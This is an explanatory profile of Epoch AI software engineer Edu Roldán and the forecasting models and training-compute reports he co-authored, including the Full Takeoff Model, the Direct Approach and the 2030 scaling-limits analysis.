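# Edu Roldán: his work at Epoch AI on forecasting models and the growth of AI computing

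## Who is Edu Roldán, and what does he do at Epoch AI?

Edu Roldán is a software engineer at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that gathers data on artificial intelligence and forecasts its progress. He helps maintain its website and assists its researchers with programming, according to his staff profile, Epoch AI's *Edu Roldán*, as it stood on 26 November 2026. He was on the seven-person team that founded the organisation, then called Epoch, in 2022. Epoch AI lists him as an author of five works it published between January 2023 and March 2025. They are three models of AI progress or its economic effects and two reports on the computing used to train AI systems.

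His job title was the same on 20 April 2026, when Epoch AI's online team list showed him as one of five Software Engineers in a staff of 23. The only other founders listed as staff were Jaime Sevilla, the executive director, and Anson Ho, a researcher. The founders' profiles that accompany *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's own copy of its 2022 launch announcement, give his title as Senior Software Engineer and list much the same duties. But Epoch revised those profiles at some point after the launch, so that title could date from any of several years, and it may just be a loose variant of the current one.

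### How Epoch AI began

Epoch AI started as a spare-time project. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a *Time* profile of Sevilla, traces it to 2020, when Sevilla began a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen and noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of academic papers and recorded how much computing power and data had gone into each significant model. The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his PhD and called for volunteers, who became the initial Epoch team.

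It is unknown whether Roldán was one of those volunteers. Henshall does not mention him, and being on the first team does not prove he was one, since Villalobos was also on that team and had joined the work before the call went out.

The group published its first big result in February 2022. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems going back to 1952. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. By 2022 the trend for the biggest models had reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the speed of an A100, a chip that data centres rent out for AI work, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At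 that speed, one A100 would take about 250 years to perform 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. The slope of each line gives a doubling time. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, or slightly more than quadrupled each year. The group also thought they could see a separate trend for very large models from large companies, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, and their training compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

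Earlier estimates varied widely. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, using 15 systems, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov, who added seven later models, had found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. Their own split between ordinary and very large models is less well supported than the rest of the paper. They sorted the systems by intuition, justified the sorting afterwards with a statistical threshold, and had only 16 systems in the upper group. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

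Roldán is not an author of this paper. Its six authors are Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Villalobos, who make up all of Epoch's founding team except him. He is also not among the nine people credited with the dataset or the thirteen thanked in the paper. He may have helped without being credited, or he may have arrived after the work was done.

The paper's reception encouraged Sevilla to look for philanthropic funding. In April 2022 the group held its first retreat, where the members decided to form an organisation and picked the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. *Epoch AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on the organisation, dates the public announcement on Epoch's site to 23 June. The announcement appeared on the forum four days later. Five of the founders signed the forum post. Roldán and Ho did not, but the post names both as members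 of the founding team.

In the announcement, the founders set out to study when and how people will develop transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which Roldán later co-wrote, defines this as AI that, "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". The definition depends on a system's effect on society, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. In his own report, Davidson illustrates the rough size of such a change with a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

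Epoch planned to study the question in two ways. It would collect data on the past two decades of machine learning to explain and extrapolate trends, and it would build quantitative forecasting models with techniques from economics and statistics. The founders expected to use the measured trends as inputs to the models, and to use the models to decide which trends were worth measuring. Roldán is credited on both kinds of work.

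Epoch was small, and its founders hoped to hire for two to four full-time positions that summer, at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was its fiscal sponsor, which meant that Epoch used the sponsor's legal and financial standing. Epoch's two outside advisers were Davidson and Neil Thompson of MIT. About seven months after the launch, Epoch put online a simulation of Davidson's, with Roldán's name on the post.

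*Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) appeared on a forum whose readers were much concerned with the dangers of AI. One commenter worried that publishing charts of growing models would get people excited about growing them further, and pointed out that *The Economist* had covered Epoch's data under the title "The blessings of scale". Sevilla replied that any staff member could object to a planned publication. The staff would then discuss it, hold the work back if they judged the harm greater than the benefit, and consult trusted partners if they could not agree. He remembered three in-depth discussions of this kind, none of which had led to a substantive change, and at least three other occasions when the group had dropped a project or cut information from an article. He defended openness by arguing that AI companies already had huge incentives to scale up, so talk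 about scaling would hardly influence them. That is plausible for the large companies, but it does not fully answer the commenter's worry, which was about a wider public.

Henshall reports that the Dutch government's policy paper on generative AI cited Epoch's work, as did an AI safety report commissioned by the British government. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both apply stricter rules above certain thresholds of training compute. Heim, a founder who still had ties to Epoch, told Henshall that its database had been invaluable to the people drafting such rules. By June 2024, when the profile came out, the organisation had 13 employees.

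### Two forms of one name

Roldán appears under two names. Epoch's copy of the launch announcement lists the fifth of its seven founders as "Edu Roldán", while the forum copy lists the fifth as "Eduardo Infante-Roldán". The other six names are identical. Edu is a common Spanish short form of Eduardo.

The credits for Davidson's simulation are further evidence that Edu Roldán and Eduardo Infante-Roldán are the same person. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Sevilla, "Eduardo Infante Roldán" (this time without the hyphen) and others at Epoch for programming the model and creating its "playground", a web page where visitors can change the model's inputs and see the results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the same work and lists two authors, Sevilla and Edu Roldán. Together with the matching lists, these credits leave no real doubt. A search for the short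 form of the name alone would miss Davidson's thanks, which come from someone outside Epoch's staff.

Searches under both forms of his name found no reliable account of his education or earlier jobs, and no public talks. The announcement lists the seven founders' backgrounds collectively as machine learning, statistics, economics, forecasting, physics, computer engineering and software engineering. This list doesn't establish that Roldán's background was in software engineering, because the fields don't correspond one-to-one with the founders. Villalobos had worked as a software engineer before he turned to AI, and Sevilla studied both computer engineering and mathematics.

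### The five works

These are the works that Epoch AI lists under his name, oldest first.

| Date | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2023 | An interactive model of AI takeoff speeds | Jaime Sevilla |
| 31 May 2023 | Direct Approach interactive model | David Atkinson, Matthew Barnett, Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu |
| 28 May 2024 | Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year | Jaime Sevilla |
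| 20 August 2024 | Can AI scaling continue through 2030? | Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Pablo Villalobos, Ege Erdil |
| 21 March 2025 | GATE: an integrated assessment model for AI automation | Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla, Matthew Barnett, Matej Vrzala, Robert Sandler |

Sevilla is a co-author of four of the five, and on two of those he and Roldán are the only authors. Roldán's name never comes first. An Epoch byline does not by itself mean that someone did research in the narrow sense. Robert Sandler, GATE's last author, appears on the April 2026 team list as a product designer. These bylines also reveal little about Roldán's everyday work, since people who keep a website running seldom get a byline for it.

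The May 2024 report returns to the question of *Compute Trends* with a larger database, so Roldán did eventually publish in the line of research that Epoch began with. The forecasting models also use the concept of effective compute. In the summary of his report that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson defines it as "a measure that combines compute with the quality of AI algorithms". Suppose one team trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second team finds a method that gets the same result with half as many operations. If the second team also spends 10²⁴ FLOP, it has used twice as much effective compute as the first, although its chips did the same amount of arithmetic. Forecasters can use this measure to put better chips, bigger budgets and better methods on a single scale, and then ask how much effective compute AI needs before it can do a given share of human work.

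## What did he help build to forecast when AI could automate most work?

In 2023 Epoch published two interactive forecasting models online, and Roldán is named on the posts that presented them. The Full Takeoff Model, from January, simulates how quickly AI goes from being able to automate some mental work to being able to automate all of it. The Direct Approach interactive model, from May, estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Newer forecasts have superseded the numbers in both.

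### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson designed this model to estimate takeoff speed, which he defines as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights each task by its economic value in 2020, meaning the total pay that people earned for doing it. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it replaces.

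Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he explains that the length of the interval matters because a short takeoff leaves less time for people to notice danger and do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and for the technology to spread beyond a few owners.

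The model follows the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Each simulated step begins with companies spending money on computing and on research into better chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute. AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks. Some of these tasks are in the ordinary economy, so world output grows and companies have more to spend on the next training run. Others are in AI research and chip design, so algorithms and chips improve faster. The program then recalculates effective compute and repeats the cycle.

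Davidson took the size of these gains from a standard economic model of automation. If AI takes over half of all tasks, human workers can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output at least doubles. Output rises further if there are many more AIs than there were workers, but the tasks that still need people limit the increase. With Davidson's best guess for how strong that limit is, even unlimited AIs could raise output only eightfold. Under the same formula, AI multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2 when it automates 20% of tasks, and by between 4 and 64 when it automates 75%. The full model adds work that only machinery can do, which lowers these upper limits.

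The most important inputs concern how hard the tasks are for AI. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and training it to do 20% of them would take 10³². He calls the ratio between the two, 10,000, the effective FLOP gap. He based it on several weak clues. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a ratio of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a ratio nearer 100. He considered any ratio from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

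Other inputs determine how fast the world crosses the gap. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For algorithms, the return was about 1.25 doublings. He also assumed that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, after which the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

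A simple calculation without automation gives a takeoff of eight years, the time needed to cover four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) at half an order of magnitude a year. When Davidson modelled investment and its bottlenecks in more detail, still without automation, takeoff lengthened to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy then cut it to about five. A Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, brought the median down to about three years. This was partly because the random draws tended to produce smaller gaps and partly because they allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

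| Percentile | Takeoff, default inputs | Takeoff, aggressive inputs | Year of full automation, default | Year of full automation, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 2043 | 2033 |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 2100 or later | 2054 |

The takeoff figures include only the runs in which AI could automate everything before 2100. The aggressive version lowers the median compute needed for full automation from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson's personal estimate has the same three-year median but a wider 80% range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he adjusted the results by eye for things the model leaves out.

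A wider gap makes takeoff longer, since AI has further to go after the 20% mark. But if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also lets AI reach 20% with less compute, so it starts to speed up research earlier and full automation arrives sooner.

### What Epoch did for Davidson's report

Davidson supplied the economics, and he credits Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas. Epoch AI wrote the program, ran the simulations and built the website. Alongside the playground, it published the results of the Monte Carlo analysis with its 10,000 random samples, the more aggressive variant, a sensitivity analysis and a side-by-side comparison of scenarios. It also wrote an interactive mathematical description of the model.

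For the random sampling, the program drew each input from between a conservative and an aggressive value, and it linked inputs that should move together, such as the growth of spending in different areas of AI. It redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and chip design. For the sensitivity analysis, Epoch moved one input at a time across its range and held the others at their best guesses. The compute needed for full automation mattered most for takeoff speed, followed by the gap. Next came the penalty for adding researchers, which reflects that doubling a research staff does not double its progress.

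The code is public in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository. Anyone can copy a spreadsheet of inputs, change the values and rerun the analyses. The repository records 692 changes to the code. Its front page still carries the warning "I don't recommend looking at the code right now."

Davidson credits Roldán as one of the model's programmers and thanks him and his colleagues for "many helpful suggestions". He does not say which parts Roldán wrote or indicate that Roldán was responsible for the economic assumptions.

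### Objections to the Full Takeoff Model

The most serious objection is that AI might not improve smoothly. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer would not have been shocked if some new trick pushed AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. One example of such a trick was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer regarded this as a qualitative change, which would not show up in a measure of how much compute an algorithm saves.

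Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect that someone may find a new approach to AI that works far better than the current one, which would make calculations about compute irrelevant. They often cite human evolution, where a modest change from ape ancestors led to space travel. Davidson replied that this was a single example, that evolution differs from AI research in important ways, and that the argument changed his view only slightly. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He also raised his own probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly to allow for such jumps, but he made that adjustment outside the simulation, so playground users couldn't see its effect. Alexander concluded that the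 model describes how the current approach to AI will proceed, and that readers can accept or reject it on those terms.

The reviewer's other main complaint was about the evidence for the gap. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid tasks are than the easiest, and AI's progress within a single skill is weak evidence of that. For example, AI had passed the best humans at the board game Go while it was still very bad at other tasks. Several of Davidson's clues were also lower limits, so the reviewer thought he should take the highest of them instead of averaging, which would widen the gap and lengthen takeoff. Davidson concedes part of the point in his published summary, where he notes that comparisons of brain size ignore AI's uneven strengths, but he kept his best guess of 10,000.

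Alexander also questioned Davidson's guess that the "wake up" would come around 2034. He thought that date already seemed far too conservative within months of the report's release. Later evidence supports the general direction of his and the reviewer's criticisms. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with updated data his model gives median dates for human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

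### The Direct Approach

Davidson based his estimate of the compute needed for full automation mainly on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* report, which starts from estimates of the computing done by the human brain. Epoch's next interactive model started instead from the measured performance of language models. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed this method in February in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, and in May they worked with Roldán, David Atkinson and Ben Cottier to turn it into a forecast.

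A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A scaling law describes how its average prediction error falls as developers make the model bigger and train it on more text. Epoch AI used a law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the average error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The difference L − E measures how far the model's writing departs statistically from human writing.

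That difference determines how long a model can pass for a human. When a judge reads a text that could come from either, each token provides a little evidence, on average L − E. If this average is 0.01, a perfect judge who starts undecided needs about 220 tokens to gather the roughly 2.2 units of evidence required to be 90% sure. People need more tokens than a perfect judge. Epoch polled its own staff on how many more and settled on a median of 53 times as many, so a human judge would need nearly 12,000.

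Epoch used the length of a scientific paper as the threshold, reasoning that AI able to produce research indistinguishable from human scientists' work would probably be transformative. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Because the right length was uncertain, the default settings gave an 80% probability that it was between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens.

More compute lowers L − E, but slowly. With the formula's exponents and the best split of compute between a bigger model and more text, halving L − E takes roughly 90 times as much compute, and so does doubling the length of text that fools the judge. The range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens alone corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The scaling law comes from experiments, but the answer still depends heavily on guesses about judges and text lengths. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports trials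 of different settings on Epoch's page, in which changing either guess shifted the predicted dates.

To get from compute to a date, the program projects three trends:

- **Investment.** The largest training run of 2023 costs $61 million. Spending then grows at a rate based on Epoch's data about past training runs, up to a limit set as a share of world output.
- **Hardware.** A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, so the largest run comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Later chips give more for the same money.
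- **Algorithms.** Efficiency starts from the rate that Epoch had measured in image recognition, about 2.5 times a year. The program multiplies this rate by a guess at how much faster or slower language models improve, and it caps the total gain.

Multiplying the three gives the effective compute available each year. In each simulated run, the program draws the inputs at random and checks when effective compute passes the requirement. The probability for a given year is the share of runs that have passed the requirement by then. Unlike Davidson's simulation, this one doesn't model AI speeding up its own development. Past trends continue until they approach their limits.

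Convergence Analysis reported in May 2024 that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Henshall quoted the 2033 figure in *Time* a month later. He included Sevilla's caution that this was just one model, and that Epoch staff's personal predictions ranged from a decade to a century away. *Time* had first printed "a year" instead of "a decade", and corrected it the next day.

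The table in Epoch's post now shows an earlier median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch revised the model several times. In October 2023 it raised its assumptions about how fast spending and algorithmic efficiency would grow, which would bring the date forward, but both outside reports of 2033 came after that revision. Epoch's list of changes does not explain the difference. In March 2024 Epoch switched off the interactive controls because they did not work with its new website, though the code is still available.

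### An upper bound used as a forecast

The main criticism of the Direct Approach is that it estimates the wrong quantity. An AI could transform science without writing like a human scientist, so matching human writing might take much more compute than transforming science requires. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) writes that the method yields a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold.

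A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Matthew Barnett's essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, saying that Epoch seemed to be using an upper bound as its overall view. Barnett disagreed. He replied that he had adjusted the original distribution downwards, and that his own estimate was centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He agreed that the model linked in the essay made this confusing. In the essay, which is also on Epoch AI's site, he defended a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, a more cautious forecast than the interactive model's.

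His reply clears up what he believed, but people who saw only the model's chart were still seeing a date based on an upper bound. On 31 July 2023, Epoch changed the model to address this. On a logarithmic scale, it reduced the distance between each estimate and 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run so far, to five sevenths of what it had been, so an estimate of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

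Epoch later tried to reproduce the Chinchilla scaling law and found inconsistencies in DeepMind's published data. Convergence Analysis found that correcting for them moves the forecast earlier. The forecast also depends on the law holding at scales far beyond those at which anyone had tested it.

### Later forecasts

By 2025 forecasters had more direct evidence from measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) summarise METR's original finding that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR had predicted from this trend that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. In November 2026 METR reported faster progress, with a doubling time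 of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, uses METR's coding results rather than comparisons with the brain to estimate how much effective compute advanced AI needs. It keeps the idea of a feedback loop from AI research. Its median date for fully automating coding was about 2032, and one of its authors gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2085 after allowing for what the model leaves out.

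In March 2025 Epoch released GATE, a later model with a loop like Davidson's. GATE's median for human-level AI is 2034, according to the AI Futures model's developers. In September 2025 Sevilla and his colleague Yafah Edelman recorded a podcast, *Forecasting AI progress until 2040*. The summary on Sevilla's Epoch AI staff page mentions forecasts of coding automation and 10% economic growth, with "wild uncertainty after 2035".

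In November 2026, Kelly Hong reported that Epoch had also tested six AI models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

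## What did the reports he co-wrote find about the growth of AI training compute?

In 2024 Roldán co-wrote two Epoch AI reports about the computing used to train AI. *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, which he wrote with Sevilla and published in May, measures past growth. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August with seven authors, estimates how far that growth could go. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

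Roldán's share of the work is unknown because neither report specifies who did what. Both link to the code for their analyses, but there is no list of who wrote it.

### How fast training compute has grown

The May report updates Epoch's first compute paper, from 2022, and increases the number of training compute estimates for models released since 2010 from 98 to 333. Sevilla and Roldán thank Epoch's data team, particularly Robi Rahman and Josh You, for collecting the estimates. A model counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it was historically important, or many people used it in a product.

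Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch often has to estimate it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, describes the methods. Where possible, Epoch calculates the number of operations from a model's design and the amount of data it trained on. Otherwise it multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. If that information is also missing, it compares the model's test scores with those of other models. Epoch expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31.

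Sevilla and Roldán estimated growth with the same kind of straight-line fit as the 2022 paper. To get a range for each rate, they redrew the sample of models at random 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. They did this for several groups:

| Models | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
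| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models, recent | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× |
| Meta AI's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× |

These are 90% ranges, although the report labels those for recent language models and for Meta as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

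A frontier model here is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The 2022 paper had used a more complicated rule that compared each model with the average of its time. With the new data, the old rule would have given growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010 instead of 5.3. Changing the cutoff from ten makes little difference, since any number from 5 to 20 gives a rate between 5.15 and 5.44.

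Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started with less of it. The largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, and their compute then grew at about the same pace as that of other frontier models.

Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. The evidence for a slowdown is strong, but its size depends on whether two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. Sevilla and Roldán left them out because these programs, which used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games, are unlike most modern AI. Including both lowers recent growth from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Sevilla and Roldán tentatively suggest that growth slowed because early experiments used much less computing than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that,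 they needed large dedicated clusters of chips.

The headline figure of 4 to 5 times a year is therefore a judgement about several different trends. The lower end has better support for the largest models, and the report describes recent frontier growth as about 4 times a year.

They also checked whether this rate would have predicted the largest models of 2023. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, since GPT-4 was in the data used to estimate the rate, so they also ran a fairer one using only models from before GPT-3. It gave growth of about 3 to 7 times a year, which put the largest model of March 2023 between roughly 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls in the middle of that range, but the range spans a factor of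 ten after less than three years.

### Four limits on larger training runs

The authors of the August report took growth of about 4 times a year as given and looked for anything physical that would stop it before 2030. They examined four possible limits and estimated the largest training run that each would allow. Epoch AI gives the results, which come from a Monte Carlo analysis like the one for Davidson's model, as 80% ranges:

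| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | US power for data centres grows only as fast as utilities and analysts forecast |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Production of AI chips grows by 30% to 100% a year |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images and video are useful substitutes for text |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Developers can process more data at once as models get bigger |

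Roldán and his co-authors estimated power needs by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released that summer. Meta trained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

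By 2030, one company might be able to use about 8 GW of power for a single training run. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Ordinary internet services and cloud computing would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Roldán and his co-authors guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one training run.

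The company would probably have to spread the training run over several sites, since the report estimated that a single campus would have between 1 and 5 GW. Building more power stations would be affordable compared with the price of the chips. Expanding the grid would be harder, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years.

Chips were the next tightest limit. A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take nearly 20 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. In 2024 the main bottlenecks were fast memory and the specialised packaging that joins memory to processors. Silicon was less of a constraint, since AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them for Nvidia. The report's middle estimate was that by 2030 there would be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after allowing for those that would go to competing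 companies or be used to serve customers.

For data, they used the rule from the Chinchilla scaling law that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its adjustable values. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each value. The searchable web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a model with 25 trillion values:

6 × (25 × 10¹²) × (500 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

By the same rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. The report projected that the web would grow by half by 2030, so text alone would almost be enough if developers could use all of it. Images and video could roughly triple the supply, but this depends on how many tokens of text a picture is worth. The report estimated 2 to 290, which it called "an extremely rough guess". It also questioned how much pictures would help a model to reason. It left out text written by AI models, which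 might remove the limit altogether but would require about twice as much compute.

Latency is the time signals take to pass between chips and through a model's layers. Developers split the training data into batches. Chips can work on all of a batch at once, but they must finish one batch before starting the next. A bigger model has more layers to pass through and needs more data, so eventually there isn't enough time to get through all the batches, however many chips a company owns. In one of the report's examples, each layer takes at least 120 millionths of a second per batch and a batch holds 60 million tokens. The largest model that could then finish training in nine months would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far beyond the other limits. Larger batches would help, but past a certain size they add little to what the model learns.

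### The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

If the existing trend continued, training runs would reach roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, after six years of growth at 4.1 times a year from Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI found that none of the four limits was likely to rule out a run of that size. Power is the tightest limit. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is exactly in the middle of the range for power, so if that range is roughly symmetrical, the chance of having enough power is only about even. Epoch AI still calls the run "likely" to be feasible, perhaps partly because it considered its power estimates conservative.

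The date can be checked by hand. From GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ is a factor of 10,000.

- At 4 times a year, it takes log 10,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 6.6 years, from March 2023 to late 2029.
- At 5 times a year, it takes log 10,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 5.7 years, to late 2028.

Both reports use Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute. If that estimate were off by a factor of three, the first date would move by about nine months. Starting instead from Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, gives dates of the end of 2029 and early 2029.

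Companies may not pay for a training run of this size even if it is feasible. The report estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. A full study of whether companies would spend that much was beyond its scope, but it considered the spending plausible. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a fraction of their work would justify an investment of trillions.

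According to a calculation in an appendix, people might rationally give up 26% of their consumption every year to bring mass automation forward from 30 years away to 20. The calculation assumes that consumption becomes infinite once automation arrives, so it is much weaker support than the comparison with wages. The paper describes the calculation's assumptions as aggressive.

### What has happened since

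Measured growth has stayed at the top of the 2024 range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. The largest training run listed on Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 4 times a year from GPT-4 would give almost exactly that amount by July 2025.

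The trend since then is much less certain. Growth of 4 times a year would have produced a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, six times the size of Grok 4's. Such a run may exist without Epoch's knowledge. Josh You, who also co-wrote the August 2024 report, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The measured growth of 5 times a year therefore depends mostly on older models.

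Information about buildings and chips is better, since Epoch can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images and permits. The 6 November version of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, has about 946. A Microsoft project in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, the most of any site in Epoch's data. These figures fit the lower half of the 2024 forecast of 1 to 5 GW campuses by 2030, but no site on the list comes near the 6 GW that the forecast gives for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

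Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Under the assumptions of the August 2024 report, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months, around 40 times the training compute of Grok 4 and well above the 2026 level implied by growth of 4 times a year. Companies already have the hardware for a much larger training run than any known one, though they also need it for other work.

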